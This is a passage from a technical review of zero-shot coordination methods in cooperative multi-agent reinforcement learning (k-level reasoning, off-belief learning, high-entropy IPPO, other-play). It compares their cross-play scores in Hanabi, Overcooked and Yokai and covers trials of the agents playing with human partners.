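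Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results. They first repeated k-level reasoning in the usual order, training five levels for 24 hours each, and reached 17.17 in cross-play. Much of the improvement over 2020 therefore came from other differences in the training set-up. They then made two changes:

- They trained all five levels at once, for 24 hours in total. Each level received an updated copy of its partner every 50 training steps. This raised the cross-play score to 22.14.
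- Alongside these levels, they trained an extra agent to play with the whole hierarchy. About 37 per cent of its games were with level 5 and another 37 per cent with level 4. Agents trained this way scored 23.29 in cross-play.

Training the levels in order let each one learn private codes with a fixed partner. Level 5 agents scored 22.77 with the level 4 agent they had trained with, but only 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. When all the levels trained together, these two scores were 23.47 and 23.16.

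A partner whose policy keeps changing exposes the agent to more situations. Its actions also reveal less, because averaged over training they look more random than those of any single version. Cui and colleagues tested this by training belief models to infer hidden cards from the play of level 1 agents. The prediction error was 1.58 with only the final agent and 1.70 with a mix of copies saved during training. Training the levels together therefore weakens the same inferences that off-belief learning removes explicitly.

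A cognitive hierarchy trained the same way reached 21.42. Its top level still played mostly with the lowest levels, whose hints are less useful.

K-level reasoning needs no symmetries, belief model or imagined games, and comes within half a point of off-belief learning's cross-play score. Cui and colleagues also claim that it scores best when paired with a program that imitates human players, at 16.59 points compared with 16.00 for off-belief learning. This claim is doubtful because the original paper on off-belief learning reports 16.76 with a similar program.

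### Belief errors on unfamiliar histories

Off-belief learning needs a simulator that can continue from an imagined position, and usually a learned belief model to supply that position. Predicting a hidden hand of five cards is manageable, but other games may hide much more information.

In the cat-or-dog game, a small estimation error can bring back an arbitrary code. At level 1, Alice almost always removes the barrier, so level 2 has very few examples of her using the light. In theory, the two pets are still equally likely when she does use it. But if Bob's estimate that the pet is a cat after seeing the light on rises above 52.5 per cent, he expects more from saying "cat" than from taking the 0.5. Alice can then earn 10 by turning on the light for a cat. In another run, the error could favour the dog. Hu and colleagues found that separate runs began to differ at higher levels, which they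 attribute to noise in situations that rarely occur.

In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues trace much of the problem to a mismatch between training and use. The belief model for each level is trained on games played by that level but then used on games played by the level above. The mismatch is worst at the start, because the model is trained on short, failed games by random players, who score close to 0, and then used on long, successful games by level 1 agents, who score about 20.

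Their first remedy, off-team belief learning, trains the belief model on the kinds of history it will have to interpret:

1. The higher-level policy plays the real game.
2. At each turn, the current belief model draws an imagined hand.
3. The lower-level policy chooses the next move in a copy of the game with that hand.
4. The program uses the resulting history and hand as a new training example.

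Off-belief learning needs the model to predict which hands the higher level's actions would indicate if the lower level had taken them. Training the model directly on the higher level's games would instead teach it which hands those actions indicate when the higher level takes them. The procedure corrects for this difference one move at a time, so it works only if the belief at the previous move was already fairly accurate.

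To test the remedy, the researchers made Hanabi harder by giving players two lives instead of three. The program normally rejects imagined hands that contradict the hints, but in one version of the test it accepted them, which corrupted the imagined games. The table shows cross-play scores.

| Level | Ordinary beliefs | Off-team beliefs | Ordinary beliefs, impossible hands allowed | Off-team beliefs, impossible hands allowed |
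|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.17 | 21.05 | 16.71 | 21.15 |
| 2 | 22.92 | 23.41 | 21.24 | 23.48 |
| 3 | 23.05 | 23.76 | 22.53 | 23.83 |

When impossible hands could get through, the ordinary belief model produced a valid hand at only about 83 per cent of steps during level 1 training. Off-team learning raised this to more than 99.5 per cent. These tests were designed to make belief errors worse, so the gains are probably larger than in the standard game.

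The second remedy, off-team off-belief learning, prepares the policy itself for unfamiliar partners by training it with different partners. An off-belief agent doesn't learn a training partner's codes, as an ordinary agent would, because it interprets every past action as if the reference policy had chosen it. It still gains experience of the situations that different partners create.

Cui and colleagues applied this in standard Hanabi by letting each level also play with the levels just above and below it. Ordinary off-belief learning reached 24.10 in cross-play at level 3, then fell to 23.99 by level 5. With this change, the score rose to 24.24 at level 5, or 24.30 if the belief model also trained on the wider range of games. All these agents trained their levels at the same time, as in the work on k-level reasoning, which may be why even the ordinary version beat the scores from 2021.

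The researchers also used 3,200 recorded games from each of two outside partners. The average score rose from 14.47 to 15.66 with an other-play agent that communicates mainly through rank hints, and from 16.19 to 16.64 with a program that imitates people. Neither gain is clearly larger than the statistical error. The trained agent ended the game by losing the last life in 25 per cent fewer games with the first partner and 29 per cent fewer with the second.

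Both remedies are approximations. The researchers give no guarantee that training converges to the exact beliefs or policies.

### What the reference policy decides

All reference policies that ignore private information lead to the same grounded policy, so designers don't have to agree on the details of a random player. But if a reference policy depends even slightly on private information, it can determine which convention agents learn, and agreeing on the policy then amounts to agreeing on the convention. Suppose the reference Alice turns on the light 60 per cent of the time for a cat and 40 per cent for a dog. Bob gains 2 points on average by saying "cat" when the light is on and "dog" when it is off, so he does this instead of taking 0.5. Alice responds by always turning on the light for a cat and never for a dog, and they earn 10.

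A random reference policy has the opposite limitation, because agents can build conventions only from actions that carry information. In the guessing game of Ma and colleagues, a card shown at random gives no information about the target. The level 1 guesser therefore ignores it, so the hinter has no reason to prefer one card to another, and level 2 starts from the same position as level 1. The agents never learn to show a card that resembles the target. Ma and colleagues observe that neither other-play nor off-belief learning uses such resemblances, although people find them obvious.

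The reference policy also stays the same throughout a game. An off-belief agent keeps interpreting its partner's hints the same way even if the partner has been using a different convention from the start. Hu and colleagues point out that people often adapt to each other during a game, and that agents would need fundamentally new methods to do the same.

Off-belief learning does poorly even in the lever game that motivated other-play. The player who moves second assumes that the first chose at random, so each of the nine levers that pay 1 is worth 0.1 and the tenth, which pays 0.9, is worth 0.09. Both players therefore pick at random among the nine and earn about 0.11 on average, instead of the 0.9 they would earn by both choosing the tenth.

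Further levels do not help, because level 1 already avoids the tenth lever. K-level reasoning fails for the same reason, as Hu and colleagues recognised after their experiments in 2020. If the reference policy chose the tenth lever 12 per cent of the time instead of 10, both players would choose it.

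## High-entropy training, and the methods compared on the same games

Off-belief learning needs a reference policy, a belief model and imagined games. Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary IPPO needs none of these in Hanabi if designers raise one setting, the entropy coefficient. They also proved that, in an idealised version of the algorithm, a high enough coefficient leads every run to the same equivariant policy.

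### Why a high coefficient leaves only one policy

The entropy of an agent's choice after history $h_i$ is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i)) = -\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid h_i)\log \pi_i(a \mid h_i).$$

A policy's entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it picks all actions equally often. Policy gradient algorithms change a policy in small steps, in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. An entropy bonus also pushes the policy towards random choice, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

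In the idealised version, the policy is a table with separate action probabilities for every possible history. It stops changing when the two influences balance everywhere, which happens when

$$\pi_i(a \mid h_i) = \frac{\exp(Q_i(h_i, a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(Q_i(h_i, b)/\alpha)}.$$

As before, $Q_i(h_i, a)$ is the reward agent $i$ can expect from action $a$ if everyone then follows $\pi$.

Arbitrary conventions survive in self-play because they reinforce themselves. If one robot starts to favour swerving left, swerving left becomes more valuable for its partner, which then favours it too. Dividing by $\alpha$ weakens each of these responses. When $\alpha$ is high enough, a small preference in one robot produces a smaller one in the other, and the preference dies out.

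Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold above which this happens for all conventions at once. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. With a very large coefficient, rewards hardly matter. Close to the uniformly random policy there is exactly one policy at which the two influences balance.
2. A policy with strong preferences cannot keep them, because the push towards randomness outweighs any possible difference in reward. Training therefore brings every policy close to the random one.
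3. From there, training always moves towards the balanced policy, so no other balanced policy exists.
4. Since there is only one balanced policy, it must be equivariant, for the same reason as in off-belief learning.

Separate runs therefore end with the same policy and score as well in cross-play as in self-play. Designers don't need to know any of the symmetries, but they have to find a suitable coefficient by experiment, because the proof only establishes that a threshold exists.

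The theorem covers only exact gradient flow, in which the policy follows the true gradient continuously. Real algorithms take steps of finite size and estimate the gradient from sampled games. An earlier version of the paper claimed that such noisy training would also converge with probability 1, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, though they still think it is true. The paper now has a weaker result, that if training with finite steps converges above the threshold, it can only converge to the balanced policy. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, which Hanabi requires because it has too many histories for a table.

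### The threshold in a small game

Forkel and colleagues trained five joint policies at each of six entropy coefficients from 0.4 to 1.4 in the three-action game, where matching on action 1 or 2 gives a reward of 2 and action 3 always gives 1. Training stopped breaking the symmetry between actions 1 and 2 once the coefficient reached somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2.

The formula above gives a more precise figure. Suppose your partner chooses action 1 with probability $p + \delta$ and action 2 with probability $p - \delta$. Action 1 is then worth $8\delta$ more to you than action 2, so you choose them with probabilities of about $p + \delta'$ and $p - \delta'$, where

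$$\delta' = \frac{4p}{\alpha}\,\delta.$$

The preference shrinks if $\alpha$ is above $4p$. Action 3 is worth $2p$ more than either of the other two when nobody has a preference between them, so $(1-2p)/p = e^{2p/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = 4p$ makes the right-hand side $e^{1/2}$, so $p$ is about 0.27 and the threshold is about 1.10.

At this point each agent chooses action 3 only 45 per cent of the time, and a pair earns about 0.70 on average. After training, the designer applies greedification, which replaces the random policy with one that always takes its most probable action, choosing evenly if several are tied. In this game, both agents then always choose action 3, which raises the return to 1.

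Greedification keeps an equivariant policy equivariant. It also works when training has left the agents very random, as long as the best action is still slightly more likely than the rest. A designer can look for the threshold by training several runs at each entropy coefficient, greedifying them all, and raising the coefficient until self-play and cross-play scores agree.

### Two ways of rewarding randomness

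Many algorithms that encourage randomness instead maximise the expected return plus the total entropy of an episode:

$$J(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{Ent}(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t))\right].$$

This maximum-entropy objective looks much like the rule in the theorem, but it also rewards agents for reaching situations where they can act more randomly later. The theorem's rule, like the entropy bonus in IPPO, only makes agents more random in the situations they reach.

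Forkel and colleagues show the difference by adding a second round to the game with three actions. If the agents earn a reward of 2 in the first round, they reach the second, where each chooses among ten actions that give no reward. Choosing at random there adds an entropy of $2\log 10$, or about 4.6. Two agents that always choose action 1 in the first round therefore have a total entropy of about 4.6. Two agents that choose at random in the first round have a total of only about 3.2, because they seldom reach the second.

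Under the maximum-entropy objective, agents gain by agreeing on either action 1 or action 2, and a higher entropy coefficient increases the gain. Separate runs can still settle on different actions, no matter how high the coefficient is.

### When the safe reward wins too early

Above the threshold, all runs agree on a policy, but it may be a poor one. The method works in Forkel and colleagues' cat-and-dog game, where revealing the animal carries a 3-point penalty. At coefficients from 7.5 to 7.9, Alice already preferred to reveal the animal, but Bob still guessed an animal if he saw the light, so a code had formed for an action Alice rarely took. From 8.1 upwards, Bob took the safe reward when he saw the light, and the greedified agents earned the full 7 points with any partner.

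The method fails when the penalty for revealing the animal is raised to 8. Revealing and naming the animal is still the best equivariant policy, but it now earns 2, only one point more than bailing out. Forkel and colleagues' agents bailed out above the threshold.

A calculation with the same formula explains the result. If Alice slightly favours one code for the light, Bob's guesses shift towards that code, which makes it more valuable to her. Each round of this feedback multiplies her preference by $200g/\alpha^2$, where $g$ is the probability that an undecided Bob names a given animal (about 0.32), so the preference dies out only if $\alpha$ is above about 8.0. The cost of revealing doesn't appear in this condition, so the threshold is the same in both versions of the game.

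With $\alpha = 8$, however, Bob acts so randomly that he names the animal correctly only 71 per cent of the time even after seeing it. Showing it to him is therefore worth about 6.8 points instead of 10. If revealing the animal costs 3 points, the remaining 3.8 still beats the safe reward of 1, but if it costs 8, the result is a loss. At the higher cost, Alice would prefer revealing to bailing out only if $\alpha$ were below about 4.0, but at that level the agents develop a code for the light, so no coefficient gives the right policy.

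Greedification cannot help here because it happens after training, when Alice already ranks bailing out first. Other-play and off-belief learning at a low temperature should still find the better policy in this version.

Forkel and colleagues give a second example with a single round. Two players earn 3 if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 2. They earn 2 if both choose action 3, and nothing if they choose differently. Strangers should choose action 3. But agents that act almost at random match about equally often on every action, so they learn to value actions 1 and 2 more. After greedification, they choose between these two actions and earn 1.5 on average.

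The original lever game has the same structure, so agents that act almost at random undervalue the 0.9 lever. Gradually lowering the coefficient towards the threshold does not change this, because the 0.9 lever would first have to be chosen as often as the others, and even then it would be worth less. High-entropy training should therefore fail in the game that motivated other-play, as off-belief learning does.

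In general, a very high entropy coefficient makes agents rank actions by how well they would work if everyone, including the agent itself, then acted randomly. This resembles the first level of k-level reasoning. High-entropy training works when some range of coefficients is low enough for agents to rely on each other but high enough to prevent arbitrary codes, and not every game has such a range.

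### Hanabi with two to five players

Hanabi does have such a range. Forkel and colleagues trained IPPO agents with recurrent networks at ten coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 and found the best two-player cross-play score at 0.05. They then trained new seeds at 0.05 so that picking the luckiest runs would not inflate the reported score. They also wrote their own version of off-belief learning. The table shows cross-play scores after greedification, from four seeds per method, or five seeds in the five-player game.

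| Training | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, coefficient 0.01 | 15.45 | 3.57 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| IPPO, coefficient 0.05 (0.08 for five players) | 24.45 | 24.28 | 24.10 | 21.27 |
| The same with a public-private network | 24.46 | 24.55 | 24.30 | 23.59 |
| Off-belief learning, new version | 24.30 | 24.47 | not run | not run |

The public-private network keeps a memory only of information that all players share, and processes the partners' cards separately without memory. Off-belief learning also uses this design, so the last two rows are the fairest comparison. IPPO scores 0.16 points higher with two players and 0.08 higher with three. Off-team learning had the best earlier two-player score, also 24.30.

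These leads are small, with reported errors of about 0.02. More importantly, a standard algorithm that uses neither symmetries nor beliefs about the partner does about as well as the specialised methods.

At the low entropy coefficient, the problem doesn't show up in self-play scores. Agents scored between 24.09 and 24.76 with their own partners at every player count, but groups of four or five agents that had not trained together scored almost nothing. Raising the coefficient to 0.05 lowered the two-player self-play score by only 0.03 points.

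The entropy coefficient is not the only setting that matters. IPPO learns partly from rewards the agents actually received and partly from a network's predictions of later rewards, and a parameter called $\lambda$ controls the balance. A low $\lambda$ relies more on the predictions. If their errors happen to favour one colour, the agents can learn to favour it as well. With a coefficient of 0.05, Forkel and colleagues obtained these two-player scores:

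| $\lambda$ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 1.0 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

The main results use $\lambda = 0.9$. With a coefficient of 0.10, $\lambda = 0.8$ was enough to reach a cross-play score of 24.32, so the $\lambda$ needed depends on the other settings.

The baseline is also unstable. In this second set of experiments, four runs with a coefficient of 0.01 and $\lambda = 0.9$ averaged 22.78 in cross-play, while the main table reports 15.45 for what appear to be the same settings. The improvement from a higher coefficient could therefore be from under 2 points to 9, depending on which seeds are used for the baseline. A high coefficient does seem to make good cross-play much more consistent.

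Forkel and colleagues also paired agents trained with different coefficients, since two designers might well choose different values. These agents cooperated almost perfectly if both coefficients were high and close together. Networks without memory, which see only the latest observation, needed much higher coefficients than recurrent ones. Forkel and colleagues suggest that this is because they have to rely on very specialised signals to communicate at all.

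One IPPO run took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor with two players and more than 100 hours with five. Off-belief learning took more than 240 hours to reach level 6 with two players or level 4 with three. Most of the difference comes from training the levels in sequence, since six levels need 35 billion steps and one IPPO run needs 10 billion.

Searching for a good entropy coefficient by training ten values with four seeds each takes at least 1,600 hours for two players, more than six complete runs of off-belief learning. Designers can avoid much of this search if a good value is already known for their game and network.

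### Overcooked and foraging

Forkel and colleagues also trained IPPO agents on the five standard Overcooked kitchens, with 48 seeds per entropy coefficient in four of them and 16 in the fifth. Earlier work on Overcooked had used coefficients between 0.005 and 0.1. The cross-play scores of greedified agents could keep rising as the coefficient increased to 0.50, and in some kitchens self-play scores did too.

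Without greedification, scores fell at the highest coefficients, because a cook who often moves at random wastes time and gets in the way. Scores rose after greedification, which means these agents had still learned which actions were best. Overcooked may suit the method because a few random steps seldom ruin a dish and neither cook has private information to signal.

The results were weaker in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where one cook has to infer the recipe from what the other does. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* tried a wide range of entropy coefficients there. The setting with the best self-play score reached 208.6 with familiar partners but 120.6 with others, with a statistical error of 51.2. The gap closed only at coefficients that considerably lowered self-play scores. High-entropy training's slight lead over other-play in cross-play also came from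 the best of several settings, and the paper does not report results for that setting on new seeds.

In Level-Based Foraging, where two agents must collect apples together, a higher entropy coefficient improved both self-play and cross-play scores over ordinary IPPO. The two scores were close at several settings, but self-play was always higher.

### Yokai, where every method keeps a gap

Near-perfect scores in Hanabi make it hard to compare methods there. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) turns another cooperative card game into a test for zero-shot coordination. The simplest version has nine face-down cards, three in each of three colours. Two players win by moving the cards so that each colour forms one connected group.

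On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves a card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on a face-down card. A hint shows one or two colours. It can be ambiguous, and players may put it on a card of a different colour. Players can't look at or move a card once it has a hint on it.

Instead of taking a turn, a player can end the game. Each hint still face down is worth 5 points, and each one that players have turned over but not placed is worth 2. A placed hint adds a point if it is correct and subtracts one if it is wrong. With four hints, players can in theory score up to 20, but a pair that uses them all correctly and never stops early scores only 4. A pair that stops before the cards are in their groups gets nothing or a small penalty. Good players therefore stop as soon as they can infer that the cards are sorted, often without having seen every card.

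A player might look at two cards, find that both are blue, and move one next to the other. A partner who knows that one is blue can then infer the colour of the other, but only if the partner understands why the first player made the move.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained each method with 12 random seeds. To test coordination separately from memory, they let agents keep seeing the colours of cards they had already looked at.

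| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play games won by stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 18% |
| High-entropy IPPO | 7.5 | 4.1 | 50% |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 63% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 53% |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 47% |

Pairs drawn from five people averaged 5.7 points over 25 games without the memory aid. They played a practice round and then five games per pair, so they had some chance to get used to each other.

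Ruhdorfer and colleagues emphasise that this ranking is the reverse of Hanabi's. The evidence is good for off-belief learning, which scores at least 2 points below other-play at every level. It is weaker for high-entropy IPPO, whose cross-play score differs from other-play's by less than its statistical error of 0.8. Johannes Forkel and Constantin Ruhdorfer worked on both this paper and the one that proposed high-entropy training, so poor tuning by a rival group is unlikely to explain the result.

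Other-play's cross-play score agrees with Wolski and colleagues' results for their 11 variants. In one variant, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest, so results from only a few runs could be quite misleading.

#### What limits each method

For other-play, Ruhdorfer and colleagues used colour permutations and rotations of the board. The choice of symmetries made a large difference:

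| Symmetries used | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Colours only | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Rotations only | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Both | 6.6 | 4.8 |

If training uses only colour permutations, agents can still agree to gather the first colour they find in the top left corner. A designer who copied the list of symmetries from Hanabi would therefore lose more than half of the cross-play score. Even the full list does not cover mirror images of the board or conventions that depend on the order of events, such as repeating or switching after a success.

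Other-play needed a fairly high entropy coefficient as well. Its cross-play score rose from 1.1 at a coefficient of 0.01 to 4.8 at 0.05, but at 0.08 the agents learned nothing useful. Combining relabelling with high entropy helped but did not close the gap.

High-entropy IPPO on its own ran into the costly-reveal problem. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments with Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the entropy coefficient was too high for agents to learn effectively. A plausible reason is that stopping early requires trusting a partner's moves, which are unreliable when the partner often moves at random.

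In an extreme example, high-entropy agents in three-player games closed the gap between self-play and cross-play by ending the game immediately, scoring 0.9 in both. This still earns some points because the starting cards happen to be sorted about 4 per cent of the time, and an immediate win with three players is worth 25 points. Other-play scored 3.0 in self-play and 1.2 in cross-play. With four players, no method reached 1 point even with familiar partners.

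In Yokai, off-belief learning loses an advantage it has in Hanabi, where the rules guarantee that hints are true. A Yokai hint placed by a random player reveals nothing about the card underneath. Level 1 agents therefore have to rely mostly on what they have seen themselves, and higher levels have to build all other inferences from there. The belief model became much more accurate when it learned from level 1 agents instead of random ones, but its accuracy hardly changed at later levels.

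Off-belief learning also needs more computation and memory in Yokai. An imagined game must continue until the same player acts again, which takes two steps in two-player Hanabi but eight in Yokai, because each turn has four steps. Ruhdorfer and colleagues had to cut the number of parallel games from 1,024 to 256 to fit training into memory. They believe theirs is the first implementation of the method outside Hanabi, so later versions may do better.

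They conclude that agents fail to keep consistent beliefs with unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, a belief concerns a card in a fixed position in someone's hand, but in Yokai, agents have to track moving cards, interpret unreliable hints and decide when both players know enough to stop. Other-play agents that stopped early won 93 per cent of the time with their own partners and 83 per cent with others. The figures for high-entropy agents were 99 and 69 per cent.

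Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict card colours from the agents' memory states. The classifiers were less accurate in games with unfamiliar partners, which fits the diagnosis. But they were trained only on games with familiar partners, so they would probably lose some accuracy even if the agents' beliefs were just as good.

Without the memory aid, other-play agents scored 0 with the standard recurrent network and 0.3 with a network designed for longer memory. In the full game of 16 cards, even ordinary self-play agents scored 0 with their own partners. For now, these harder versions test general learning ability more than coordination with strangers.

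### Requirements, guarantees and costs

The costs below come from different games and computers, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | What designers must supply | What the theory guarantees | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | The game's exact symmetries | The best average return between randomly relabelled copies of one policy, but not that separate runs find the same policy | Similar to self-play per step, though agents may need longer training | Choosing between "repeat" and "switch"; codes that no listed symmetry changes; the Card Alignment Game |
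| Other-play with tie-breaking | Exact symmetries and a shared random network | A solution to the label-free coordination problem | Many trained policies per designer | May select an odd convention; impractical in large games |
| Equivariant networks | Exact symmetries | An equivariant policy, if averaging covers complete histories | One run of the network per symmetry for every decision | Codes that no listed symmetry changes; agents with strongly conflicting codes |
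| Learned relabellings | Self-play policies that differ in their conventions | None that the search finds every useful relabelling | 144 billion steps for the second round of the search in Hanabi | Low scores in the Grounded Coordination kitchen |
| Off-belief learning | A shared reference policy and temperature, a turn order, and a simulator that can start from imagined positions | One policy per level, if beliefs and values are exact | Over 240 hours per seed for level 6 in two-player Hanabi | The lever game; large gaps in Yokai |
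| High-entropy IPPO | A suitable entropy coefficient, usually found by trial | One equivariant policy, for tabular policies under exact gradient flow | Over 40 hours per seed in two-player Hanabi, plus the search for a coefficient | The cat-and-dog game when revealing costs 8; the Card Alignment Game; Yokai |

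## Play with people and with partners trained by other methods

Cross-play tests agents with partners trained by the same method. Outside the laboratory, an agent is more likely to meet people or agents trained by other methods. The few trials with such partners suggest that doing well in cross-play helps less than researchers had hoped.

### The step from cross-play to human play

Hu and colleagues originally offered cross-play only as a screening test. They considered a high cross-play score necessary for playing well with people, but did not claim that it was sufficient.

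The agent with the best cross-play score may not be the best partner for a person, although other researchers have often assumed that it will be. Agents can fail with people for reasons that don't make them fail with each other. Separate runs can settle on the same conventions, as Rainbow's did, but people may not share them. An agent might also ignore a hint that any person would consider obvious, and a partner trained the same way may never expose this weakness because it may never give such a hint.

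### The 2020 trial

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with each of two bots, without being told anything about either. One bot was the best agent trained with other-play and the auxiliary task. The other was a leading self-play agent from 2019, also picked for its cross-play score. To reduce the influence of luck, two people played each deck, one with each bot.

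| | Other-play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Statistical error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games in which the pair lost all its lives | 45% | 85% |
| Matched decks with the higher score | 15 | 3 |

The bots tied on the remaining two decks. If each bot had been equally likely to win each of the other 18, the other-play bot would have won 15 or more about 0.4 per cent of the time.

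This is good evidence that the other-play bot in the trial was a better partner for these players than the self-play bot. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference in average score runs from about 3 to 10 points. The trial provides much weaker evidence about the two training methods. Recruiting more players would not have solved this problem, because the trial included only one agent from each method and separate runs of the same method can differ widely.

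The scoring was also generous, because pairs kept their points after losing all their lives. If those games had counted as 0, the other-play bot's average would have been at most 13.75 and the self-play bot's at most 3.75, even with perfect scores in every other game.

Cross-play scores can be a misleading guide to how well a bot plays with people. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds, but less than half of that with people. The other-play bot's method scored only about one point higher in cross-play, although its pairings included different network designs. With people, the other-play bot scored 6.6 points higher than the self-play bot.

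The other-play bot's score of 15.75 was respectable for the time. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 points for pairs of people on the website Hanab.live and 15 for the best rule-based programs playing with people. The comparison is rough because the players and conditions differed. But the rule-based programs relied on an explicit model of how people play, and the other-play bot did about as well without one.

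### Scores and preferences in the 2021 trial

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, asked people what they thought of their AI partners. Their learned agent, supplied by Hu, was also trained with SAD, other-play and the auxiliary task. They compared it with SmartBot, a hand-written rule-based program that uses common human conventions and scores about 23 points when playing with a copy of itself.

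After a practice game, each of the 29 participants played three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers balanced the order and did not reveal which agent was which. Participants rated the agents after every game and compared them directly at the end.

The researchers found no significant difference in score between SmartBot and the other-play agent (p = 0.709). Results varied widely between people, so the agents may still have differed in quality. One participant's total over three games was 57 points higher with SmartBot, but the four participants with the next largest differences all did better with the other-play agent. People also scored higher in their second set of games, probably because they were still learning.

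Participants' preferences were much clearer. They favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about matters such as which agent they preferred, trusted and understood, and which played better. They were divided only on which agent required more mental effort. Some comments suggested that the other-play agent required little effort because participants had given up trying to work with it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

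Three participants gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot even though each had scored 24 out of 25 in a game with the other-play agent, one of them twice. One had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and only 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who considered themselves most experienced rated the other-play agent lower than the other ten did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner.

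They also point out that other-play assumes a partner who has prepared to play with strangers. Hanabi players, however, often agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterwards. Other-play can discourage a private code based on colours, but it cannot teach an agent what experienced players normally mean by a hint. SmartBot had an advantage because its programmer had built in some of that knowledge.

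Siu and colleagues criticise the 2020 trial by Hu and colleagues for using only two decks, so they let the decks vary freely in their own trial. The criticism seems mistaken, because Hu and colleagues report 20 comparisons on matched decks.

### Partners trained by other methods

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial with 241 people and eight agents. The paper also measures how well agents play with partners trained by other methods. Lucas and Allen introduced this measure in 2022 along with Any-Play, a training method that adds a reward for diversity.

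Let $V(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ be the average score of two agents, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be different ways of producing agents. The two kinds of cross-play are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{intra-algorithm:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim \alpha,\ \pi_j \sim \alpha}\left[V(\pi_i, \pi_j)\right]\\
\text{inter-algorithm:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim \alpha,\ \pi_j \sim \beta}\left[V(\pi_i, \pi_j)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

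The first is ordinary cross-play between separate runs of one method. The second averages over all the other methods in a chosen pool, which can include hand-written programs. Siu and colleagues collected publicly available Hanabi agents and had every pair play 125 games. The table gives the scores of six agents they later tested with people. The other two were a random bot and a weaker rule-based program.

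| Agent | With a copy of itself | Intra-algorithm | Inter-algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play with auxiliary task | 23.90 | 23.00 | 16.40 |
| Any-Play with auxiliary task | 23.13 | 22.00 | 16.13 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 21.27 | 21.17 | 12.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.43 | 23.30 | 14.82 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.17 | 23.93 | 13.54 |
| SmartBot | 23.29 | – | 10.39 |

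Every learned agent scored about 6 to 10 points lower when its partners were trained by other methods. The level 4 off-belief agent had the best intra-algorithm score and the largest drop. Level 2 did better than level 4 with partners trained by other methods, perhaps because the higher levels add conventions that only off-belief agents follow.

Other-play ranked first with outside partners, narrowly ahead of Any-Play. However, several agents in the partner pool were versions of SAD, the method the other-play agent was built on, so other-play may have benefited from similar partners. A pool with more off-belief agents or rule-based programs could produce a different ranking.

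#### What people thought of the same agents

Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, and the researchers left out the first game of each set. Participants then answered questions about teamwork, trust and predictability, and the researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating.

The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings and scored more points with people than the other-play and Any-Play agents did, even though those two had played best with partners trained by other methods. Off-belief learning may have an advantage with people because a level 1 agent takes hints literally and the higher levels build on that, which is closer to how a person might approach an unfamiliar partner.

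The other-play agent and SmartBot received similar ratings. Siu and colleagues say this largely agrees with past research, but in their 2021 trial people clearly preferred SmartBot. The mix of players may explain the difference. In the earlier trial, dislike of the other-play agent came mainly from experienced players, and the later trial included many people who had never played Hanabi.

The researchers also calculated how well various measures predicted the teamwork rating, leaving out the random bot:

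| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Inter-algorithm cross-play | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score in the participant's own games | 0.20 |
| Intra-algorithm cross-play (learned agents only) | 0.23 |

Siu and colleagues were surprised that agents' scores with each other could predict people's ratings better than the people's own scores with those agents. But the 0.23 figure comes from only five learned agents, each with a single cross-play score, and three of the five used off-belief learning. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect that people liked the off-belief agents. It does not show that people would like another method more if its cross-play score improved.

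Participants could also press a button when their partner made a questionable move. When they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent should have known that the card was unplayable in 43 per cent of cases. Siu and colleagues suggest that such blunders help explain the low ratings of other-play and Any-Play. In games between agents, however, these two blundered at a rate of about 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent for off-belief learning at levels 2 and 4. Such a small difference cannot explain much, unless it was larger in games with people. The paper on the 2021 trial had already suggested adding a filter to block obvious mistakes, which would be a simple way to test the explanation.

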